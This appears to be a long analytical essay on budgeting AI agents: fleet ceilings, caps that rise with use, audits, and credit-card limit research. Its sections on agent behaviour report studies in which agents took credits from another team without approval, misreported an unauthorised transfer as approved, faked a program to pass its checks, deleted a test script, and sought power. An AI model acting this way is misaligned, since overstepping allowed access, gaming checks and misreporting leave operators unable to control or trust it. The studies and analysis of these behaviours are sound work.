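A manager who approves each increase separately sees 50 requests for $1,000 and may never notice that they add up to an extra $50,000 a month. The fleet ceiling makes the individual increases much safer. A single malfunctioning agent can lose $1,000 more than before, but the whole fleet can lose $10,000 less. The limit on the fleet's total loss matters because a faulty update may make all the agents that run on the same model fail in the same way.

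The ceiling can be well below the sum of the individual caps because agents rarely all have a busy month together. Suppose each agent's need has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \$200$. To cover needs up to three standard deviations above average, separate caps would have to be $1,200 each, or $60,000 in total. If $n$ agents share a pool and the correlation between any two agents' needs is $\rho$, the standard deviation of their total need is

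$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}$$

If the agents' needs are independent, the standard deviation of their total is about $1,414, and a ceiling of $34,200 gives the pool the same margin of three standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.2, the ceiling must be about $43,900. If all needs rise and fall together, it must be the full $60,000, so sharing saves nothing.

The individual limits are still useful under the ceiling. Without them, one runaway agent could spend the whole $40,000 and stop the other 49. With a limit of $2,000 each, it would take 20 such agents to spend it all.

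GitHub uses a similar structure for Copilot, its AI programming assistant. Each licence adds a monthly amount of credit to a company-wide pool. GitHub (2026) introduced pooling partly so that others could use the credit one person leaves unused. The disadvantage, according to GitHub's *Managing AI credits*, is that one person's use reduces what everyone else has left. Administrators can therefore set a limit for each user, and a user who reaches it is always blocked from using more credits.

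The company-wide limit is weaker. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* gives the example of a company that pays $7,600 a month for 400 licences and sets a $5,000 budget for use beyond the pool, for a maximum bill of $12,600. The setting that stops use at the limit is off by default, so that maximum holds only if an administrator turns it on. A company can also exempt a team from the overall budget, but that team's own limit then adds to the maximum bill.

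A shared total is also harder to enforce than separate caps when messages get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents that may make one payment each. The second agent pays. The first sends its payment but never receives a reply, so the system assumes it has failed and returns its allowance to the pool. The second agent uses that allowance to pay again, and then the first agent's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although each transfer looked correct.

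Zhu and Wang's system keeps an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof that the payment didn't happen. Spending stayed within the total in their tests with simulated crashes, delays and repeated messages, but this method may lock up some money for payments that never went through. Zhu and Wang also prove that two agents that can't communicate risk overspending if both are free to spend the same unassigned dollar. Each agent therefore needs its own share beforehand to keep working while cut off, and shares can move freely only while the agents can reach a common record.

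### When every agent needs more

Suppose a supplier raises its prices and all 50 agents need $1,000 in the same month. The work requires $50,000, but the ceiling allows $40,000. If the company serves requests in the order they arrive, it rewards the agents that spend fastest, including any that pad their requests. If it gives every agent $800, it may leave all 50 jobs unfinished. It could instead fund 40 jobs fully and postpone ten, but someone would have to rank the jobs.

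Research on dividing tokens supports ranking tasks over giving them equal shares. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) divides a fixed number of tokens among questions according to how much each is likely to benefit. The paper reports the largest gains over equal division when tokens are scarcest, because equal shares are then too small for many questions. Some questions get nothing, since the model probably can't solve them within the budget. In *ZEBRA*, an allocation agent rates how critical each phase of a job is from 0 to 1, and the least critical phases lose money first when the budget is tight.

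These methods need honest estimates, and agents that rated their own work could give every job a 1. The company could use Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota and let each agent label only a fifth of its jobs critical over the year. But a price rise affects all the agents at once, so their needs are no longer independent, and agents that used up their critical labels in spring would have none left.

Agents could also build up claims on the pool in quiet months. *Credit Fairness* (2026) discusses a scheme called Karma, in which agents earn credits when others borrow their unused share and spend credits when they borrow. This gives an agent a reason to release what it doesn't need. It is still unknown whether agents could gain by misreporting their needs under the general version of the scheme. Credits can determine who gets the $40,000, but the pool would still be $10,000 short.

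A person can raise the total, but if 50 requests for more money arrive at once, prices may have risen or a faulty update may have put every agent into the same loop. The company should check supplier invoices or its order book before it adds money.

### Managers and language models

All these economic models describe someone who wants more, understands the rule and cares about what happens later. The case for letting AI agents influence their own shares depends on the agents having these traits, but the fleet ceiling works without them because it stops spending regardless of what the agents want.

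An AI agent may have no stake in next month's budget. If a new copy of the model handles each task and can't see the others, no copy has to weigh one large label against another. The first 20 copies to ask may get the 20 labels, even if their tasks are small. The quota would work better if one coordinating agent saw the whole batch before assigning labels. The threat of emptying an account, like the threat of a lower cap, deters only agents trained to respond to future limits. Once Malenko's account reaches its maximum size, headquarters gives the manager a cash bonus instead of more budget, and it is unclear what could replace the bonus for software.

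The agent also has to predict how much it will need. *BAMAS* (2025), a method for assembling a team of language models within a cost limit, relies on typical token counts because the exact number isn't known before a run. An agent that can't tell large tasks from small ones will mislabel many of them under any quota, even if it reports honestly. An agent can understand the rule and still break it, as the runaway script in Sonthalia and colleagues' study showed.

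If an agent is honest and well informed, the quota does some harm, because it forces the agent to mislabel tasks in any month when the number of large tasks isn't exactly 20. The company would do better to accept the agent's labels and keep only the ceiling. A company should therefore test whether language models report their needs truthfully before it chooses a quota.

The economic models fit best when the agent belongs to an outside vendor that charges by use. The vendor can learn the rule, wants next year's contract, and earns more when its agent labels more tasks as large. It can also change the agent's instructions or training in response to the rule, so the company may face a self-interested participant even if the language model has no such interest.

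## Can an agent manufacture the appearance of need?

A division manager who likes a large budget will exaggerate the division's needs if that helps to get one. Whether an AI agent does the same is an empirical question. It matters most for a cap that rises with use, because a little unneeded use one month raises the cap and allows more the next.

### Twelve rises

Suppose the company raises the purchasing agent's cap by 25% after any month in which the agent spends at least 80% of it. The cap starts at $1,000, and the company needs $600 of supplies a month. An agent that buys only what is needed never reaches the $800 trigger, so its cap stays at $1,000. An agent that pads its orders to 80% of the cap gets its cap raised every month.

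| Month | Cap | Spending that triggers a rise | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $800 | $200 |
| 2 | $1,250 | $1,000 | $400 |
| 3 | $1,563 | $1,250 | $650 |
| 6 | $3,052 | $2,441 | $1,841 |
| 9 | $5,960 | $4,768 | $4,168 |
| 12 | $11,642 | $9,313 | $8,713 |

After twelve rises, the cap in dollars is

$$1{,}000 \times 1.25^{12} \approx 14{,}552$$

and the agent has wasted

$$\sum_{k=0}^{11}\left(800 \times 1.25^{k} - 600\right) \approx 36{,}166$$

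Under a fixed cap of $1,000, the agent could have wasted at most $4,800 in the same year. A person might hesitate to spend $36,000 just to raise a limit, but the expense doesn't deter the agent because it is spending the company's money.

A constant level of waste soon stops raising the cap. A careless agent that spends $1,000 a month on work that needs only $600 has its cap raised twice, to $1,563, but the next increase requires spending $1,250. To keep raising the cap, an agent has to spend 25% more every month on the same work. Such growth in spending should make an auditor suspicious, although a growing company could produce it for a while, and so could an agent that uses most of whatever budget it has.

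### Motive, habit and waste

An agent might deliberately pad its resource use because it has worked out that using more raises its cap. It would have to know or guess this rule and have some use for a larger cap.

An agent can also exaggerate its need out of habit, without planning to. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks and never penalises it for cost, training strengthens extra checks and retries, because they sometimes rescue a task and never count against the agent. A company that picks a model by its success rate alone will also tend to pick an expensive one. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared eight models on 500 real programming problems and found that the models that used more tokens generally solved more of them. There were exceptions: GPT-5 did well at low cost, while Kimi-K2 cost the most and solved the fewest.

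Padding can also be plain inefficiency. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Agents also struggled to recognise problems they could not solve. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved. Lin and colleagues found the same over-optimism in five other agents, which kept working on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user.

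None of these agents could earn a bigger budget by using more, so they weren't wasting resources to get one. Their waste is still large enough to trigger a rule that raises the cap based on use. An agent whose costs vary this much will have some expensive months by chance, and each one can raise the cap permanently if the rule never lowers it.

When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting, the predictions were systematically too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. An agent padding its forecasts to get a larger grant would predict too much. For a company that sizes grants by its agent's forecasts, a shift from underestimates to overestimates would therefore be a warning sign.

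A spending record can't show why an agent spent $800 in a month when $600 was enough. The company can learn more by changing the rule and watching how the agent responds.

| Change | Deliberate inflation | Learned habit | Plain inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that its cap is now fixed | Padding stops | Padding continues | Padding continues |
| Lower the trigger from 80% to 60% and tell the agent | Spending drops to just above 60% | Little change | Little change |
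| Repeat the same task many times | Spending is high whenever the cap is at stake | Spending is consistently high | Spending varies widely |

These are predictions, and the last two columns are hard to tell apart. To separate habit from inefficiency, a developer could compare two versions of a model, one trained with a penalty for cost and one without. The agent's written reasoning may also help. If the agent writes that it is ordering extra toner to protect its cap, its motive is clear, but it could have the same motive without writing it down.

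### Tokenmaxxing

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that some Meta employees left agents running for hours in 2026 to inflate their token counts on a leaderboard. An employee had built the leaderboard without being asked to, and it tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees. It was named "Claudeonomics" and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the news site The Information reported on it.

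Amazon staff similarly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard, according to a Financial Times report retold in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees feared managers were watching anyway.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, collected accounts from engineers at several companies. One at Microsoft admitted to asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and to having it build prototypes only to throw them away. The engineer only wanted to avoid seeming to use too little AI, and didn't care about the leaderboard. Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend, and some looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. Salesforce also had monthly limits of $250 and $170 on two coding tools, but engineers who reached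 a limit could exceed it by pressing a button.

These episodes show that people will inflate a usage measure when they think a high number helps them, even if the reward is a joke title or a vague sense of job security. The meters were accurate, because staff did use the tokens, but it is much less clear how much of that use was waste. Meta's chief technology officer said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, so some heavy users may have been doing valuable work.

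These cases are weaker evidence about agents, because people decided to inflate the usage numbers and told the agents to do the pointless work. Those people wanted status among their colleagues rather than a larger budget. But if an agent's cap rises and falls with its use, an employee who relies on the agent has a reason to give it pointless work, even if the agent has no interest in its cap.

### Busy loops

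*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of conference slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes an older case from computing in which users faked need to get the resource itself. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. To qualify, users added busy loops, code that occupies a processor without doing anything useful. The company's rule was almost the same as the purchasing agent's 80% trigger. Ghodsi and colleagues don't name the company or say how many users did this, so the case is an anecdote, but it is the closest real parallel to an agent padding its use to get a higher cap.

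In their second example, a cloud provider set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, "map" and "reduce". Some users found that the map quota was low, so they disguised map work as reduce work. A principal that caps tokens and outside services separately could have the same problem if an agent pays a service to do work that its token cap would have stopped.

Ghodsi and colleagues designed a rule that keeps users from gaining by making false claims of need. The scheduler finds the resource each user takes the largest share of, and keeps those shares equal across users. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. Ana gets two-thirds of the memory and runs three tasks, while Ben gets two-thirds of the processors and runs two. If Ana falsely claims to need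 2 processors per task, the processors run out sooner, and she gets only enough memory for 2.25 tasks, plus processors she can't use.

*Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) extends this result to needs that change over time. If every task uses some of every resource, users gain nothing by declaring more demand than they have. But a user can still fool the scheduler by combining several tasks into one. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) gives the example of two users with identical tasks on a cluster that has room for four such tasks. If both report honestly, each gets to run two. A user who instead submits a task three times the real size can get three-quarters of the cluster. Someone may have to inspect the task itself to detect the lie.

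The guarantee also assumes that users want resources only for their real tasks, so it fits poorly when an agent benefits from the extra spending itself or pads its demand out of habit.

### How language models report and request

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether language models tell the truth when lying might benefit them. They used matching markets, such as school admissions, in which each applicant submits a ranking and a rule assigns the places. Five agents, running on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied for five places in 100 trials per setting. Each agent had a true ranking but could submit a different one. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made lying as easy as possible.

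Under two of the rules, which Hoshino and colleagues could compare with similar experiments on people, the agents told the truth substantially more often than people did. But the agents' honesty didn't closely follow their incentives. A rule under which lying never helps did not always produce more truthful rankings than one under which lying sometimes helps. A company therefore can't assume that agents will report honestly just because its rule makes honesty the best policy. GPT-5.2 also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons for longer might find more opportunities to lie.

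Honesty can also depend on the model. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding the item's true value is always the best strategy. The winning bidder valued the item at 90. One Llama model bid 90 in all 30 trials, while a smaller one did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

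The smaller model was probably imprecise rather than strategic, since some of its bids were too high and others too low, with an average error of less than one unit below the correct bid. The item went to the right bidder every time with both models, so the outcomes alone would not have revealed the difference. These were small open models, but the result suggests that a company should retest its agent's reports whenever it changes the model.

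Agents can overstate a fleet's total need without saying anything false. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and there was enough, or if it held back when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. In 43 runs, larger models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and smaller models 53.8%. Agents requesting at random, with a probability matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it 25.9% or 31.3% of the time, depending on the set-up.

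The agents lost points for requesting too often, so greed is a poor explanation. Mori and Johnson think the agents made the same choice at the same time because they reasoned in similar ways from the same recent history. The comparison between larger and smaller models is less reliable because other settings also varied. A company with 50 copies of one model risks having many of them ask for more resources in the same week, and a rule that ties the cap to demand would treat that surge as growth.

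### Taking resources without permission

Other tests measure whether agents acquire resources that their task doesn't require or that their instructions forbid. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models administered a Linux computer and attempted 2,800 tasks in total. Another language model checked for "power-seeking", which included hoarding resources, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those judgments. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.6% across the models. The average rate for acquiring resources was 0.87% before correction.

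Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its cases to confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks and started on them before they were assigned. An agent confused in this way would use more than its task required without aiming to gain anything. Rates were also higher on longer tasks, at 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. No task allowed more than 25 turns, so the tests couldn't measure how an agent behaves when padding would take months to benefit it.

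*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget was running short and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent could run a job under an account with a higher quota than its own. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some runs in which the instructions allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

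Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 baseline runs and in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure was blocked, the largest increase they found. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. In a different version of the task, Gemini Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance, so a company relying on the agent's account would have believed the transfer was authorised.

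A fixed cap can also block the official path by stopping an agent partway through a job. It removes the reward for padding but may give some agents a reason to look for money elsewhere. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked as well. A company with a hard cap should therefore give its agents a way to report a shortage, even if a report never raises the cap automatically.

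Low rates like these are reassuring only if the cap-setting rule doesn't magnify the damage. Suppose one agent in a hundred would pad its spending to raise its cap under the 25% rule. A company with 50 purchasing agents would have about a 40% chance of having at least one such agent, and its expected waste over the year would be about $18,000.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether language-model agents inflate their resource use when their cap rises with their own past use. The matching and auction tests involve what agents report rather than what they use, and the tests of power-seeking never reward an agent for having used more.

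Researchers could test this by having an agent do the purchasing for twelve simulated months in which the true need is always $600. They would explain the 25% rule to the agent in some runs, apply it without telling the agent in others, and use a fixed cap in the rest. If the agent spent more only when it knew the rule, that would be strong evidence that it deliberately inflated its spending.

The researchers would also have to give the agent a use for a higher cap, such as a project later in the year that $1,000 a month can't cover. Otherwise it would have no reason to pad, and honest behavior would prove little. They would need many runs too, because even if none of 60 independent runs showed padding, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, about how often agents took the shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*.

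### Measuring finished work

The most direct remedy is to stop treating use as a sign of need. If the cap depends on finished work, an agent that reads the same file forty times gets no higher a cap than one that reads it once. For the purchasing agent, the company would have to measure how many supplies the staff use rather than count completed orders, because a padded order also arrives and looks complete.

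The company would also have to decide how much budget each piece of finished work deserves, and people are not very good at guessing this. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each programming problem would take a developer. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A short trial may work better than guessing. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a cheap probe that predicts how many tokens a new programming task will use. It also reports that clearer instructions can substantially reduce the cost of some tasks, so some of what looks like padding may be caused by the principal's vague instructions.

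Agents can fake finished work too. In Azarm and colleagues' tests, after GPT-5-mini failed to build a database program, it read the file that would check its work and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. GPT-5.2 once deleted the test script after struggling with a task. Grok 4 Fast never opened the test files and never cheated in this way, although it finished fewer tasks. A company that pays for results should keep its checks where the agent can't read or change them.

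### Charging whoever asks

A price can discourage padding if whoever does the padding also pays the price. Staff at Meta and Amazon weren't paying for their tokens, and the purchasing agent isn't paying for its toner. A surcharge on repeated requests works only if the agent pays it from a budget it will need later. A price can also be too weak to change behavior, as Google's charge for reserved memory was.

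Prices should work better on the people and companies behind an agent. If a department pays for its agent's use out of a budget it could spend on something else, its staff have less reason to give the agent pointless work. An outside vendor that charges a fixed price for each finished task, rather than by the token, pays for its agent's unnecessary work itself.

A scheduler can also penalize padding by lowering an agent's priority. Sadok, Campista and Costa propose a version of Ghodsi and colleagues' scheduler that gives priority to users with lower average past use. This reverses the effect of the 25% rule, because padding now makes it harder to get resources later. It helps even if the agent is wasteful out of habit and never thinks ahead, because the other agents go first when resources are short. But an agent with a lot of real work also loses priority.

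The fleet's budget affects how much an agent can gain by exaggerating its need. In the simulations in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), agents had the most to gain from misreporting when resources were neither very scarce nor plentiful. When resources were plentiful, agents got their full demand anyway. That reasoning applies to agents that want only enough for their real work, but an agent that exaggerates its need to raise its future cap has a reason to do so even when the budget is large.

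### Auditing a sample

Audits can catch padding whatever the agent wants. Suppose a reviewer picks five of the purchasing agent's dollars at random each month and traces each one to the order it paid for. In the first month of the 25% rule, a quarter of the padder's spending is padding, so the chance that all five checks miss it is $0.75^5$, or about 24%. In the second month, padding makes up 40% of spending and the chance falls to 8%. The agent is very unlikely to go undetected in both months, and by then it has wasted only $600.

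This assumes that the reviewer recognises padding on sight. If she recognises only one padded order in five, the agent has about a 15% chance of going four months without being caught. By then it would have wasted about $2,200 and its cap would be above $2,400, which is still far better than $36,000. An audit threshold would concentrate her effort on large purchases, but the agent could then spread its padding over small ones, so she should also check some of those.

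Token use is harder to audit than toner use. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that anyone who read the prompts could see the waste, because the tasks were pointless. Shopify's head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are working on, and the company cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day. The cut-off has caught runaway agents, but it would probably miss an agent that increases its use by 25% a month.

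Unnecessary steps inside a useful task are the hardest to spot. A reviewer may not know whether an agent really had to read a file again, but she could rerun a sample of finished tasks several times each under a tighter cap and check whether the work is just as good. One success under the tighter cap isn't enough to show that the original run was wasteful, because even an honest agent's resource use can easily double from one run to the next.

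## Does a higher limit create its own demand? Evidence from credit cards

An agent could drive up a cap tied to use even if it never pads its orders. If it finds more to buy whenever it has more money, each increase leads to spending that helps justify the next one. No published study appears to have measured this loop in AI agents, but economists have measured how credit limits affect people's spending and how that spending affects their limits.

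### Why lenders start low

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender can see their credit score, credit report and stated income. It can learn how they spend and repay on the card only by watching the account. Lenders therefore often give riskier customers a low limit and raise it if the account goes well, a strategy known as "low and grow". This works less well against bust-out fraud, in which a borrower repays reliably just to get a higher limit and then abuses it.

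*Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) studies this strategy using records that large US banks file with the Federal Reserve. The records run from 2014 to 2024, cover more than 70% of US credit card balances, and show whether the bank or the customer initiated each increase. Subprime borrowers, those with the lowest credit scores, had an average limit of $700 on a new card and $2,700 five years later. For borrowers with the best scores, the average rose from about $12,000 to $15,000.

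The subprime figures overstate how much a typical limit grew, because many of the accounts with the lowest limits closed or defaulted. Among cards that stayed open through 2024, the average limit still rose from $1,300 to $2,300 over five years, an increase of about 75%.

The summary *More Credit, More Debt* (2026) reports that banks, rather than customers, start about 80% of credit limit increases. About 12% of cards get an increase each year. In a typical quarter, about 4% of cards get an increase and 0.5% get a decrease.

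### Which accounts get an increase

Banks don't publish their formulas for raising limits, so Bord and colleagues compared accounts that got increases with those that didn't. Customers who carried debt from month to month were about twice as likely to get a bank-initiated increase as those who paid in full. The chance was highest for customers whose debt was between 30% and 70% of their limit. Carrying that much debt raised the chance about as much as a 60-point improvement in credit score. Customers who owed more than 90% of their limit were no more likely to get an increase than customers with no debt.

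Income matters much less. Fulford and Stavins, in *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule*, followed accounts at five large banks that together hold about half of the US market. Of the customers who reported a higher income, 31% got a higher limit in the same month, but so did 19% of those who reported a lower income. US law requires lenders to consider whether a customer can afford the payments, but Fulford and Stavins found that this rule almost never affects a limit, because actual limits are far below what it would allow.

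Banks have a reason to favour customers with moderate debt, who pay interest and can still borrow more. At a Turkish bank described in Aydin's online appendix, the sales division first estimated how a higher credit limit would affect revenue and the risk of default. The bank then filtered out customers with poor risk scores or past missed payments.

Unlike Google Cloud's quota adjuster, card lenders treat a balance close to the limit as a warning. A principal who followed the lenders' approach would investigate an agent that keeps hitting its cap before raising the cap.

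### What follows an increase

Raising a customer's limit immediately lowers their debt as a share of the limit, but Bord and colleagues found that the share returned to its old level within six to eight months. Before a bank-initiated increase, the average account in their data had a limit of about $7,560 and debt of about $2,100, or 28% of the limit. The average increase was about $2,520. Once debt is back to 28% of the new limit, the customer owes about $2,800, or $700 more. Using this kind of calculation, Bord and colleagues estimate that debt grows by about 30% of the added limit.

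The pattern was very similar among accounts that carried less than 28% of their limit as debt. These customers could already have borrowed more, so running out of credit doesn't easily explain it.

Bord and colleagues stress that the 30% figure doesn't prove that higher limits cause borrowing. Banks try to pick customers for higher limits who will borrow more, and some of those customers would have borrowed more anyway.

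Aydin (2022), in *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions*, dealt with this problem by running an experiment at a large bank in Turkey. The bank had approved 45,307 customers for a credit limit increase they hadn't requested. Aydin grouped them by how much of their limit they were using, then chose 12,683 at random to wait nine months while the rest got their increases straight away. The increases averaged $1,600, about one and a half times a customer's monthly income. Since chance decided who waited, a later difference in spending between similar customers who waited and who didn't must come from the higher limit.

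For each extra dollar of credit, customers borrowed and spent 11 cents in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year, or about $180 and $450 for an average increase. The effect also appeared among customers far from their old limit and among those with savings they could have spent instead. The first-quarter figure is probably more reliable, because the comparison group waited only nine months for a higher limit.

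Responses also differ a lot between customers. US lenders often set limits by credit score, so a customer just above a cut-off gets noticeably more credit than a nearly identical one just below it. In *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions?*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared such customers across 743 cut-offs. They found that an extra dollar of limit raised borrowing after a year by 59 cents among customers with the lowest scores and had no effect among those with the highest.

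### When the loop stops

More use leads to a higher limit, which leads to still more use, even when everyone is honest about what they need. How long this continues depends on how strongly spending responds to a higher limit and how much use triggers an increase.

Let an agent's monthly spending be $a + mc$, where $c$ is its cap, $a$ is what it would spend however low the cap was, and $m$ is the part of each extra dollar of cap that it ends up spending. The rule raises the cap as long as spending is at least a share $\theta$ of it:

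$$\frac{a + mc}{c} \ge \theta$$

If $m$ is at least as large as $\theta$, the condition always holds and the cap never stops rising. If $m$ is smaller, the increases stop once the cap passes

$$c^* = \frac{a}{\theta - m}$$

A purchasing agent that spends $600 under a cap of $1,000 and would spend $900 under a cap of $2,000 has $m = 0.3$ and $a = \$300$. The table compares it with an agent that spends $600 whatever its cap, under a rule that adds 25% each time.

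| Use that triggers an increase | Final cap, constant spending | Final cap, responsive spending | Monthly spending of the responsive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the cap | $1,000 | $1,000 | $600 |
| 50% | $1,250 | $1,563 | $769 |
| 40% | $1,563 | $3,052 | $1,216 |
| 30% | $2,441 | Never stops rising | Never stops rising |

With a trigger of 80%, a response as strong as the one in the credit card data is too weak to start the loop. A single busy month could still raise the cap to $1,250, and the agent would then spend $675 in an ordinary month instead of $600. If the rule never lowers the cap, the company pays that extra $75 every month from then on.

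The loop is stronger for credit cards because banks often raise limits when customers carry moderate debt, and debt tends to return to the same share of the limit. A customer who owed 40% of the limit before an increase and returns to 40% afterwards is just as attractive to the bank as before. Banks slow the loop because they are less likely to raise a limit that they have already raised in the past three months.

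A low trigger also sends most of the new money to the agents that respond most to a higher cap. In the table's third row, both agents start with the same cap and the same spending, but the responsive one ends up with nearly twice the other's cap. The company may have meant to reward the agent with more work to do, but the rule only detects which agent spends more when it can.

### Tempted and standard borrowers

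A higher limit can help borrowers pay for a car repair or get through a month without work. To weigh these benefits against the harm, Bord and colleagues built a model of households that earn, save and borrow from age 25 until death at 80. The households earn 2% interest on savings and pay 14% on card debt.

About 60% of households in the model are "standard", and borrow mainly when their income is temporarily low. The other 40% are "tempted". If $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from what a household spends this year and $\tilde{c}$ is the most it could spend, a tempted household's welfare for the year is

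$$U = u(c) - \lambda\,[u(\tilde{c}) - u(c)]$$

The second part is the discomfort of resisting temptation, and Bord and colleagues set its weight, $\lambda$, at 0.28. If a household's planned spending gives it 10 points of satisfaction and spending everything would give it 15, its welfare is $10 - 0.28 \times 5 = 8.6$. A higher limit that raises the 15 to 17 lowers its welfare to about 8.0, even if it borrows no more than before.

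The bank in the model sees a household's behaviour but not its type, and it raises limits in the same pattern as real US banks. 76% of tempted households are in debt, compared with 19% of standard ones, so tempted households receive most of the increases. Households with little debt nearly always benefit from a higher limit, but when debt is above 50% of the limit, most increases leave the household worse off.

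Bord and colleagues then simulated a ban on credit limit increases for anyone carrying debt. Standard households lost the equivalent of 0.21% of their spending, tempted households gained 3.12%, and the average gain was 1.12%. Requiring the customer's consent for every increase produced a similar average gain of 1.16%.

If the bank can redesign its formula to maximise profit, the average gains fall to 0.21% for the ban and 0.27% for consent, partly because a profit-maximising bank in the model gives fewer increases to begin with. The benefit of the consent rule disappears if all tempted households wrongly expect to control themselves, because they then accept the increases. The ban still works just as well in that case. Bord and colleagues cite studies in which 50–80% of people had limited awareness of their future self-control problems.

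Bord and colleagues chose the 40%, along with other settings, to make the model roughly reproduce US figures for debt and default, so it isn't a direct observation. It falls within the 25–60% range that other studies give for people with self-control problems. But the case for restricting increases depends on such people being numerous, and Aydin explains the extra borrowing differently. In Aydin's account, people keep a cushion against bad times, and unused credit can be part of it, so a higher limit lets them safely spend more now. Both explanations predict that people far from their limit will borrow more after an increase, so observing this doesn't show which is right.

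For agents, the cushion is the more plausible mechanism. An agent that knows its budget may hold some back in case a later step needs a lot of tokens. With a larger budget, it can run an extra search or another round of tests now and still have enough to finish. That would fit Lamb and colleagues' finding that agents generally used more tokens when told they had more, and it doesn't require agents to be tempted or to want a higher cap.

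### Bans and consent

The United States lets banks raise credit card limits without asking the customer, while Australia has banned all bank-initiated increases since 2018, though customers can still request them.

Under a voluntary industry agreement, UK lenders don't offer credit limit increases to customers who have been in persistent debt for a year. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counts debt as persistent when a customer pays more in interest, fees and charges than they repay of the sum borrowed. The FCA's *Credit card market study* (2018) estimates that this restriction makes about 1.4 million accounts a year ineligible for increases. The restriction is narrower than the ban in Bord and colleagues' model, which covers anyone with card debt that year. Citizens Advice, a charity, objected that existing customers would still get unsolicited increases unless they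 opted out.

Under the Government of Canada's *Bank Act* (1991), a bank needs a customer's express consent before it raises the limit on a personal credit card. Using the card doesn't count as consent, according to the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada's *CG-5 Consent for increases in credit limits*. Some banks asked customers to agree once to all future increases, which the agency called "evergreen" consent. In 2011 it told banks to ask each time instead.

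Cui and Smith (2026), in *Adverse Selection and Learning in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied the effects of the Canadian rule by comparing customers of banks that followed it with customers of a large bank that the regulator later found had broken it. Riskier customers were more likely to accept an offer. Customers who chose an increase had 4.6% more in overdue payments than those whose increases were automatic, and banks wrote off 1.7% more of their debt. Banks responded with smaller but more frequent increases, since they learned something about the customer from each acceptance or refusal. The total added to limits fell by only $54 per account per year. The comparison depends heavily on one bank, and on the assumption that it was already breaking the rule before the period the regulator investigated.

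The European Union has also adopted a consent rule. Its 2023 directive on consumer credit required member states to pass national laws by November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). That date has passed, but Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reports that implementation still varies between countries, and Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that Spain missed the date without passing its reform. According to the text on Lawplayer, most of the directive's provisions don't apply to credit agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026, so many current cardholders may not get the new protection.

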